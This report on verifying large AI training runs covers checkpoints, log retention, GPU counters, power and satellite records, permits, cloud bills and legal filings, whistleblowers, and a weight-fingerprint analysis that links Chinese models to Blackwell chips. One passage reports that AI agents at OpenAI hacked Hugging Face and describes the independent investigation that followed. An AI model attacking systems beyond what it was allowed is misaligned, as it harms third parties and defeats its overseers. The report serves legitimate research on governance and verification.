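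The largest of those models had about 94 million weights, and a model with a trillion is more than 10,000 times as big. At two bytes each, its weights alone would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and a real run would spread them over many more. An inspector would have to copy the weights from all the chips at almost the same moment, before the next update changed them. The method also assumes standard software, and Oygenblik and colleagues accept that a determined developer could defeat it by rewriting the software's lowest layers. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor next to each chip that could save snapshots of its memory during the run, but someone would have to install it beforehand.

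### Checkpoints

Saved copies are much easier to read. A full checkpoint, with the data needed to resume, commonly takes up 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight as the chips use it, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 each for two running averages of past slopes. For a model with a trillion weights that gives

$$10^{12} \times 14\ \text{bytes} = 14\ \text{terabytes}$$

The finished weights take up only 2 terabytes. Some training methods keep one running average instead of two, which reduces the full checkpoint to 10 terabytes.

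Developers keep many checkpoints because the newest may be corrupted, or training may have gone wrong hours before anyone noticed. Older copies also let the team measure how the model improved and continue training differently from an earlier point. But a trillion-weight run that saved as often as the Solar Open cluster did would produce 523 checkpoints, which would take up 7.3 petabytes. Developers therefore tend to keep the last few full copies and a more widely spaced series of older ones, often without the running averages.

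A surviving series of saved copies is probably the best evidence an inspector could find in the building. It shows the weights changing in stages from random values to a working model. The files usually also include the number of updates, and multiplying this by the batch size gives the amount of training data.

Checkpoints are also easy to remove without arousing suspicion. Training programs often delete old ones automatically to save space, and a busy cluster soon writes new data over the old. Many research clusters also clear their temporary storage of files that nobody has opened for some weeks. Once a developer has the final weights, it doesn't need the checkpoints to use the model.

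### How long operators keep logs

Logs take up far less room than checkpoints. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that on an academic cluster that took readings every second, the compressed logs came to 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day. At that rate, the 63 machines of the Solar Open cluster would have produced at most 350 gigabytes in 55 days, a fortieth of the size of a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights. Each server on the academic cluster had more than 5 terabytes of its own storage, enough for over a century of such logs, so operators have little need to delete them to save money.

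Common settings still delete monitoring data quickly. The collectors on the Solar Open cluster used a format that works with Prometheus, a popular monitoring database. According to Prometheus' *Storage*, the database keeps measurements for 15 days by default, though operators can choose to keep years of data. On the default setting, a 55-day run would lose its first 40 days of monitoring data by the time it finished.

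Slurm, by contrast, never deletes job records from its database unless the operator sets an age limit, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*. If the operator sets one, Slurm deletes the old records without archiving them, unless the operator has also switched archiving on. Slurm can keep usage totals for longer than the records of individual jobs, so an inspector might see that one account had used a million GPU-hours but be unable to find the job.

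Operators can also have Slurm store the script behind each job, from which an inspector could learn much more about the work. But the scripts make the database unwieldy. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table*, Ole (2025), a cluster administrator, passed on reports that upgrading such a database can take many hours. SchedMD has since made it possible to delete old scripts and keep the rest of the job record (Ole, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*). A missing script is therefore usually the result of routine cleanup.

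Some centres keep much more. Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, samples its GPUs every five seconds and sends the results and the job records to permanent storage outside the machine, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025). Wiping Polaris itself would not destroy them. Nvidia also has software that lets operators who opt in track the power use, temperature and physical location of their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

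### Counters and wear

Each GPU board has a serial number that software can read and that matches the one printed on the board. It also has a small permanent memory, called the InfoROM, that stores counters. Serial numbers are good evidence of which chips are in the building, so they matter for export controls. The counters are much weaker evidence of what the chips did.

NVIDIA describes two sets of counts for memory errors, one that resets to zero whenever the driver (the software that controls the chip) reloads and one that lasts indefinitely. For chips since the Ampere generation of 2020, NVIDIA's management tool has no option to clear the lasting counts. According to NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*, the driver replaces an unreliable row of memory with a spare and records the repair in the InfoROM. The board also keeps a running total of the driver's operating time.

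None of these records measures how much computing a chip has done. Memory errors come from defects, heat and stray radiation, and two chips that did identical work can have very different counts. The driver's time total rises whether the chip is busy or idle. The totals are also undated, so an inspector can't tell from them whether a board collected its errors during a training run or over three years of answering queries. An inspector who had read the totals on an earlier visit could learn more by comparing them. If the driver's total had risen by 1,320 hours since then, the board had been available for work for 55 days.

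A permanent record of energy use would be better, since it would at least distinguish busy chips from idle ones. GPUs add up the energy they use, but on Perlmutter's chips that total resets when the driver reloads. Permanent counters can also be wrong. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes an H100 whose counter showed 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors in one type of memory, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold. Dell attributes it to a miscalculation that a driver update fixes.

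The chips also age. Over time, voltage and heat trap charge in the transistors' insulating layers, which makes the transistors switch more slowly, and the current moves metal atoms in the wiring. After years of heavy use, a chip may need slightly more voltage to reach the same speed. To use this as evidence, an inspector would have to know how the chip performed when it was new, because chips already differ when they leave the factory. Part of the slowdown also reverses when the chip is idle. Even a perfect measurement would show only the combined effect of heat, voltage and hours of use, so two months of training would leave about the same wear as two months of answering queries at the same power and temperature.

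Some newer Nvidia GPUs have power-smoothing circuitry whose wear is slightly better evidence of training than other forms of wear. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then wait together for results, so their combined power draw jumps up and down. The circuitry wears out as it smooths these swings, and the management tool shows the percentage of its life remaining. A low percentage would suggest a lot of synchronised work, which users' queries cause less of because they arrive at scattered times. But scientific simulations can also make many chips work in step, and operators can leave the feature off. The power supplies of the GB300 do some smoothing as well. In a test with a language model in training, Nvidia found that they cut peak demand on the grid by 30%, which would also make a run harder to recognise in electricity records.

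### Depending on the host

Anyone who controls a machine can delete or alter its logs. The date on a log entry does not prove when the entry was written, because monitoring databases accept older data from other systems. Developers could sign their logs, or commit to them during the run, so that later changes would be obvious, but they do not normally do this.

Gaps in the logs are also hard to interpret. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) examined GPU failures at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany. In every case it processed where a GPU dropped out of the system, some or all of that GPU's telemetry disappeared at that moment or immediately afterwards. Missing data may therefore result from a hardware failure rather than a cover-up.

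Even a cooperative company may not supply everything at first. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had to ask for data and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They began with about 80 transcripts of what individual agents had done, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more during the first visit, but they still didn't know how much was missing.

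On their second visit, the investigators checked the transcripts against a message board the agents had used. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators could now trace 93 messages out of 100 to the exact action, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They revised their report substantially after each return visit.

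The investigators could measure what was missing because they had two records of the same events, the transcripts and the message board. An inspector could similarly compare a cluster's job list with its telemetry, its repair tickets and the operating time stored on the boards. But METR got the two records from OpenAI, and a dishonest host could remove the same events from both.

The larger the cluster, the more complete its records need to be. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check the entries, partly by repeating some of the work. The chip-hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year, and a run like Olmo 3's would use 1.2% of them. If inspectors could account for 90% of the cluster's time, the remaining 10% would still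 be enough for a run eight times that size.

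## Records kept outside the computers: power, images, payments, filings and people

A developer can delete its own logs but not the electricity company's records. Satellite operators, chip sellers, banks and permit offices may also hold records relevant to a large run, and the people who worked on it remember it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that one state can learn from outside observation, in broad terms, what another has invested in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn what the computers did.

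The table shows who holds each kind of record and which of the four claims it can support: that a run took place, how large it was, which chips it used and who carried it out.

| Record | Holder | Usual lifetime | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed meter readings | Electric utility | One or two years | Size, as an upper limit |
| Satellite and thermal images | Image companies, governments | No fixed limit, but only for the dates photographed | Size, as an upper limit |
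| Permits | Local governments | Varies | Size, as an upper limit |
| Chip invoices | Buyer, seller, bank | Several years | Chips, and sometimes author |
| Cloud bills | Customer, provider, bank | Several years | Size, chips and author |
| EU technical documentation | Developer or its EU representative | Ten years for the representative's copy | Run, size and author |
| Published technical reports | Anyone with a copy | No limit | Whatever the developer chose to disclose |
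| Staff memories | Employees and contractors | Decades, with loss of detail | All four |

### The electricity used by 2,500 chips

The middle of DePue's estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,500 GPUs for 75 days, or 1,800 hours. If each GPU draws 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run uses

$$2{,}500 \times 1.8\ \text{kW} = 4.5\ \text{MW}, \qquad 4.5\ \text{MW} \times 1{,}800\ \text{h} = 8.1\ \text{GWh}$$

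The 1.8 kilowatts is a reasonable middle value for current chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that servers run at 80% of their rated power and that cooling adds 60%. This gives about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100, 1.9 for a GPU in a small GB200 server and 2.3 for an air-cooled B200. That cooling allowance is high for a new liquid-cooled site. NVIDIA puts the overhead at 25% for its Blackwell systems, which include the GB200 and B200, and this would lower the GB200 figure to about 1.5 kilowatts.

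A training run that draws 4.5 megawatts uses as much power as almost 4,000 American homes, but that is small for an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of such sites, puts each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 147 megawatts. The run would account for 3% of one building's load. Hot weather could change the electricity bill by as much if it raised the overhead for cooling from 20% to 24% of what the computers use. The run might not add to the bill at all, because the same chips would probably have been doing other work. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a run of a given size makes up a shrinking share of the largest site's bill.

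A run on 100,000 chips would draw 180 megawatts and use 324 gigawatt-hours in 75 days. That much electricity use would be hard to overlook, but the bill would look much the same if the site had spent those 75 days answering users' queries or, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, running climate simulations, since owners want to keep expensive chips busy whatever the work is.

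An investigator who knows the type of chip can use the electricity bill to calculate an upper limit on training compute. Blackwell GPUs drawing 1.8 kilowatts each could run for 4.5 million GPU-hours on 8.1 gigawatt-hours. Parshall counts a B200 as about 2.25 H100s, which makes the limit about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The same electricity would run H100s for about 5.1 million GPU-hours, with a limit of only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An investigator who did not know the type of chip could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, before allowing for the time that chips spend waiting.

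A small run is easier to find in a building of its own because a cluster in training draws nearly constant power. Most businesses use much less at night, so their average load is about half their peak. Parshall looked at 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts and found only six whose average typically exceeded 90% of the peak. A developer could instead hide the cluster behind another customer's meter, but Parshall's rule is that the host should use at least five times as much power as the cluster. Hiding 4.5 megawatts would therefore require a host averaging 22.5 megawatts. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could hide even 3.3 megawatts. A large data centre is better cover because its own load is high and steady.

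Utilities have found hidden loads much smaller than this. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that each drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, according to Parshall. BC Hydro, the province's utility, compared the power flowing into each part of the grid with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. However, BC Hydro was looking for growers who were still drawing power, and a finished training run no longer draws any.

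### What the utility keeps

A Swedish team was able to collect xenon from the air days after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Investigators can't collect a similar physical trace of a training run. The power draw stops when the run ends, and the heat from the chips soon mixes with the surrounding air or water, where it can't be distinguished from other heat. Investigators must instead rely on records of the electricity used, and if the meter recorded only monthly totals, they can't recover the hourly figures.

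About 85% of commercial meters in the United States record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall. The federal *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees* (eCFR) requires the utilities it covers to keep demand-meter records for one year and substation logs for three. They must keep revenue summaries for five years, but these combine whole classes of customers and so can't be used to find a single data centre. A utility that loses records before these periods end must file a certified statement within 90 days of discovering the loss, whereas an AI developer normally has no duty to report that it has deleted its monitoring data.

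Canada's rules are stricter about detail. Measurement Canada's *Policy on the retention of metering information and legally relevant interval data* requires meter owners who bill by short intervals to keep their 5- to 15-minute readings for at least two calendar years. After that, they need only keep the total for each billing period, until a year after the meter goes out of use. An investigator arriving in the third year could still learn that a site had used an extra 3 gigawatt-hours in one month, but perhaps not whether the load had been steady day and night.

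Even a full set of 15-minute power readings is too coarse to show what kind of computing a site was doing. Olmo 3's main stage averaged an update about every five and a half seconds, so one reading would cover more than 160 updates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) picked out the rhythm of training in simulations, but this required at least two readings a second. Someone would have to install a meter that fast before the run and save its data.

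All of this assumes an honest utility. Parshall's analysis covers a government looking for hidden computing in its own country, where it trusts the meters. A foreign government would have to ask for the readings or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, get them by espionage. In a secret state project, the utility and the developer might work for the same government. A site can also generate its own power and stay off the utility's meter, though in the United States large generators report their output monthly and grid operators measure any power they send to the grid.

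### Satellite images and building permits

A data centre remains standing after a training run, so a satellite can photograph it at any later time. Cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that how much power is available to the computers. At a Google site in Omaha, it identified seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. But Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

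These estimates only cover capacity, but an investigator wants to know about activity. Older images help mainly by ruling out dates, since nobody could have trained a model in a building before it had a roof. Image companies sell archived pictures, and the European Sentinel-2 satellites provide frequent, free ones at low resolution, so an investigator can often work out when builders cleared the land and put the roof on.

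Thermal images come closer to showing activity, because a working data centre gives off heat. Epoch AI uses thermal images from drones to judge when a site has started operating. But each image covers only a moment, and a site that was hot one afternoon may have been idle the following week. Showing that a site worked continuously for 75 days would require a series of images, which someone would have had to order before there was any reason for suspicion. A state can also refuse drones access to its airspace.

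A separate building for the 2,500-chip run would probably escape notice. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. They cite a test in which an image classifier found all the data centres above that size and missed all four below it. At around 1 megawatt, a site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

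Permits can provide details that images don't show. A data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, their power, the address and the owner. Local governments put many of these documents online. But Epoch AI notes that even after a perfect analysis, it sometimes does not know who uses a site, because rental deals are often secret.

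### Purchases and cloud bills

Invoices are better evidence of who had which chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for 400 training runs of 2,500 chips each.

A bill for rented chips can support more of the four claims than an invoice for purchased ones. It normally lists the customer, the type of machine, the dates and the hours of use, which set an upper limit on the run's size. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate used earlier for Olmo 3, 4.5 million GPU-hours would cost $9 million. The customer and the cloud company would each keep a copy of the bill, and their banks would have a record of the payment. Tax and accounting rules generally require companies to keep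 these records for several years. To remove the evidence, the developer would need help from firms that have their own reasons to keep it. However, the bill would not prove that the customer had used the chips to train a model.

In the dispute over Kimi K3, records like these could show whether Moonshot had bought or rented GB300 servers in Thailand, as Kratsios alleged. If they existed and the American government could get them, they would be more direct evidence of access than an analysis of the weights, but they would not show what Moonshot had used the servers for.

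Wasil and colleagues propose that governments search customs data for unexplained surges in chip imports and that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. They cite a bank's report of suspicious payments that exposed an international bribery scheme in the early 2010s, after which authorities seized more than $100 million. Suspicious payments for computing are harder to pick out, because AI companies routinely make large, legal payments for it. A buyer can also use shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. A state that trains a model on a cluster it already owns may not make any new payments for computing.

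### Documents that developers have to write

Many developers publish a technical report with a new model. The developer can't take back copies that others have made, so the report may outlast every other record of the run. But it is only the developer's own account. Outsiders can check Olmo 3's report against published logs, but they can seldom do this for other models.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to draw up technical documentation, wherever the companies are based. For models already on the market at that date, they have until August 2027. Under the Act's Annex XI, the documentation must include the computing used for training (for example in FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The developer must give it to the EU's AI Office on request but does not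 have to publish it. A developer based outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from this documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. If the 2,500 Blackwell GPUs ran at 40% of their top speed, the example run would use about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the exemption would not cover it.

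California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The example run is well below that. These developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new model of this size, but the law does not require them to state the training compute or the energy used. If a developer redacts a required document, it must keep the full version for five years.

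Both laws are mainly useful for runs that nobody is hiding. The European law requires documentation only if a model reaches the market, and the Californian law requires a transparency report only if the model is released. A developer that trains a model in secret and keeps it private may never have to produce either document, and one that is already breaking a treaty could lie in them. An honest developer's files could still help an investigator by accounting for computing that might otherwise look suspicious.

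### People who know

Large training runs usually involve hundreds of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 contributors named in the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others, such as those who built and maintained the data centres. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, or about 32 repairs during the 75-day run on 2,500 chips. Spreading a run over many small sites means more people know about it. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on sites of 16 chips, Parshall calculates that a developer would need about 130 hosts, each with its own electricians and building staff.

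An investigator can question these people long after the run. Testimony is the only evidence outside the computers that can support all four claims at once. An engineer may know what the team trained, on which chips, for how long and for whom, but a technician may know only that a room full of GPUs was running all spring.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. Scher points to a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme as a model. It pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three whistleblowers shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Scher suggests that offering asylum to whistleblowers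 and their families might also encourage people to come forward.

Interviews may reveal a run even if nobody volunteers the information, because colleagues who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. It also lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, though no state has yet demanded one. Polygraphs would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency use them on their own staff.

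Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. This uncertainty seems justified for a secret state project. The SEC's programme works in a country where employees can telephone a regulator, but a government running such a project could choose a small team, watch its members and keep them away from inspectors. Regular private meetings between inspectors and staff would make this harder, but the government would have to allow them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a draft treaty, is more optimistic about whistleblowers because it assumes that states would sign only if many people already feared advanced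 AI, and that some of them would report violations.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and follow payments without the other side's permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Scher expects AI projects to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. An agency that finds a project may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the source, which makes it harder to convince other governments.

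There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over more of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that some people would remain, as managers or building maintenance staff. It also suggests that a treaty could require AI systems that do engineering work to be trained to report violations. A developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also be potential witnesses.

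## Traces of the starting values in the finished weights

A model's published weights still contain traces of the random numbers that training started from. The developer can't take the weights back once they are published, whereas an electricity company or a cloud provider can refuse to hand over its records. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used such traces to match Kimi K3 to Blackwell chips in the analysis that Unemployment Labs published on 12 November 2026. The analysis also matched five other recent Chinese models to Blackwell. The six models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

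This trace is the closest known match to the xenon from a nuclear test. Nobody at the four companies had to write anything down for it to exist, and anyone with a copy of the weights can look for it years later. It also provides evidence about the training hardware, which many developers don't disclose. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable public sign of the training chips in more than 40% of the cases it examined. But outsiders can look for the trace only if the developer releases the weights.

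### How a chip fills a table with random numbers

A model's weights are stored in tables, the largest of which can have hundreds of millions of entries. To fill these with random starting values quickly, a GPU divides the work among its processor cores, each of which runs many threads (parallel streams of instructions). PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, runs 2,048 threads per core when the table is large enough, according to Owen's *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (2026). The number of cores differs between chip families, so the total number of threads does too.

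| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper family) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell family) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell family) | 152 | 311,296 |

PyTorch's generator, Philox, gives each thread its own list of numbers. The list depends only on the seed and the thread's number, so thread 7 has the same list on every chip. The threads then write to the table in rotation. If there are $T$ threads, thread 0 fills entry 0, then entry $T$, then entry $2T$, and thread 1 fills the entry after each of those. Entry $p$ therefore receives

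$$x_p = v\big(p \bmod T,\ \lfloor p/T \rfloor\big)$$

where $v(t, j)$ is number $j$ on the list of thread $t$, counting from zero. The remainder after dividing $p$ by $T$ gives the thread, and the whole part of the division gives the place on its list. The seed fixes the numbers, and the chip's thread count fixes where each one lands.

In a toy example of the effect, one chip has three threads (A, B and C) and another has four (A to D). Both use the same seed to fill a table of 12 entries. The last column gives the weights after an imaginary training run on the four-thread chip, in which entries 4 and 7 received no updates.

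| Entry | Start, three threads | Start, four threads | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A: 0.3 | A: 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | B: −0.6 | B: −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | C: 1.0 | C: 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | A: −1.1 | D: 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B: 0.2 | A: −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 5 | C: −0.4 | B: 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 6 | A: 0.8 | C: −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 7 | B: 1.4 | D: −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 8 | C: −0.7 | A: 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 9 | A: 0.5 | B: 1.4 | 1.7 |
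| 10 | B: −0.9 | C: −0.7 | −1.2 |
| 11 | C: 0.1 | D: 0.6 | 0.9 |

The two chips agree on the first three entries. At entry 3 the smaller chip has returned to thread A while the larger one is still on its first pass, and from there on the two never have the same number in the same place. Real chips diverge in the same way. A Hopper and a Blackwell chip agree on only the first 270,336 entries, so in a table of 700 million, less than 0.04% of the values match. A table with fewer than 270,336 entries would be the same on all the chips listed above, so an investigator could learn nothing about the hardware from it.

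### Why some starting values survive

Training changes most weights but leaves some almost unchanged. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up a row only when that token appears in the text. Developers often reserve tokens for later use, and a few others never appear in the training data. The model's error doesn't depend on a row it never looks up, so the slope for every weight in that row is zero, and the weights stay at or near their starting values.

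Training changes the other weights but doesn't completely erase their starting values. Owen quotes DePue, who describes what remains as a "weak but measurable relationship". It is measurable because there are so many weights. If the correlation between the finished weights and the right starting values is $r$, and the comparison covers $n$ weights, the result lies about $r\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above what chance would produce. A correlation of 0.01 would be invisible on a graph, but over 100 million weights it would be 100 standard deviations from zero.

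The toy table allows a crude version of this comparison. Multiplying each finished weight by its starting value in the four-thread column and adding the products gives 7.45. The three-thread column gives only 0.92, most of it from the first three entries, where the two columns are identical. An investigator who had only the finished weights and the seed would correctly choose the chip with four threads.

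### Searching for the seed and the layout

In practice the investigator doesn't know the seed either, so a program has to try combinations of seed and thread count. For each one, it regenerates the starting values and checks how well they match the published weights. DePue's search covered about 6 trillion combinations.

With that many tries, some wrong combinations will match well by luck. The best of $N$ unrelated results is typically about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above zero, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion. Unemployment Labs puts it at about 8. DePue ran several tests on each model. If only the best one per model counts, Blackwell's lowest score among the six is 49 standard deviations and its highest is 1,385. Even the weakest single test that DePue reports reaches 20. The probability of a chance result at 49 is less than one in $10^{500}$, so 6 trillion tries would almost certainly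 not produce one.

DePue also kept some of the weights out of the search. According to Owen, the researchers then tested the winning combination on those weights without adjusting it. A match that came only from fitting noise in the searched weights would have failed this test.

All this rules out a chance match, but the conclusion could still be wrong. If a different kind of hardware filled tables in the same order, the match would be just as strong. DePue therefore also needed to show that the method identifies chips correctly.

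### Known models, real chips and the AMD alternative

Developers had publicly disclosed the hardware used for 24 of the models, and DePue's method gave the correct result for all 24. This is good but not overwhelming evidence, since a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get 24 in a row right about one time in twenty. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra is an especially relevant check because its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. The method gave 152 cores for this model, the same as for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

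DePue then tried to regenerate the starting values on physical chips, with results reported in SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026), a Russian news article about the study. Standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from the recovered seed. Hundreds of exact matches would be hard to explain if the seed or the layout were wrong.

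The only known alternative to Blackwell is AMD's MI300X, which the United States also restricts from export to China. It can run with 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then produces the same layouts. To tell the two apart, DePue looked at a calculation that Nvidia and AMD chips perform slightly differently. The chips would give different results for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to Owen, the published weights matched Nvidia's results for 363 of these and AMD's for none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them slightly.

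The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. The export rules make AMD even less likely, because a company that wanted to hide its use of a restricted AMD chip would gain nothing by making it look like a restricted Nvidia one.

The evidence is therefore uneven across the six models:

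| Model | Released in 2026 | Cores | Reproduced on a physical Blackwell chip | AMD excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April | 148 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 152 | No | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | 148 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | July | 152 | Yes | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October | 152 | No | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November | 152 | No | No |

Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so the table probably covers five separate runs. The two DeepSeek models match different thread counts, which suggests the company had access to two kinds of Blackwell system.

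DePue's results for other models vary, which makes a general fault in the method, such as finding Blackwell everywhere, less likely. Earlier models from all four companies show the Hopper pattern, and so do the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. Meituan says that it trained LongCat-2.0 on other specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, has Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

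DePue put the code and samples of the weights online, so other researchers can repeat some of the work. Four days after publication, SecurityLab noted that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings. The four companies do not appear to have responded publicly to the findings.

### What the match leaves open

The fingerprint identifies the chips that generated the starting values, a step that takes moments. The same chips probably did the training, because a program normally generates the starting values at the beginning of the training job. But a developer could generate them on one system and move the model to another, or use several kinds of chip during the run. Hugging Face's survey found that Chinese developers increasingly mix in domestic chips, notably Huawei's Ascend series. A run that started on Blackwell chips could therefore have done some of its computing on other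 chips.

DePue's report makes this distinction clearly. DePue's announcement on X, which PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces, was less clear. It cited "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies "have built their newest models" on Blackwell. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* also presents the allegation as one about training. The evidence is close to conclusive about where DeepSeek-V4-Flash got its starting values, but strong and circumstantial about where any of the six models was trained.

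The fingerprint also does not show how many chips the run used. DePue estimated cluster sizes from each model's size and amount of training data.

It also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them, and the legal question depends on both. Blackwell chips need an American licence for export to China, and Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported one. But Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that the export controls cover where a chip goes, not who uses it. On this view, a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can comply with the controls while serving a customer in Shenzhen.

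American officials had been examining whether companies used a loophole to send chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), and a memo in May reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwells to Chinese companies. The finished weights would be the same whether Moonshot had bought a GB300 through a subsidiary, rented it in Thailand or used one smuggled into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

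The core count can at least help check other evidence. Two days before DePue's report, Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, described a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 of these servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if the documents are genuine, the servers can't have generated Kimi K3's starting values in the ordinary way, because a B300 has 148 cores and K3 matches 152. They would fit the small Blackwell part of Kimi K2.7-Code better, though nothing in the weights connects that part to any particular server. K3's core count does fit the White House's claim that Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, but it would also fit GB200s anywhere else.

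### The American allegation against DeepSeek

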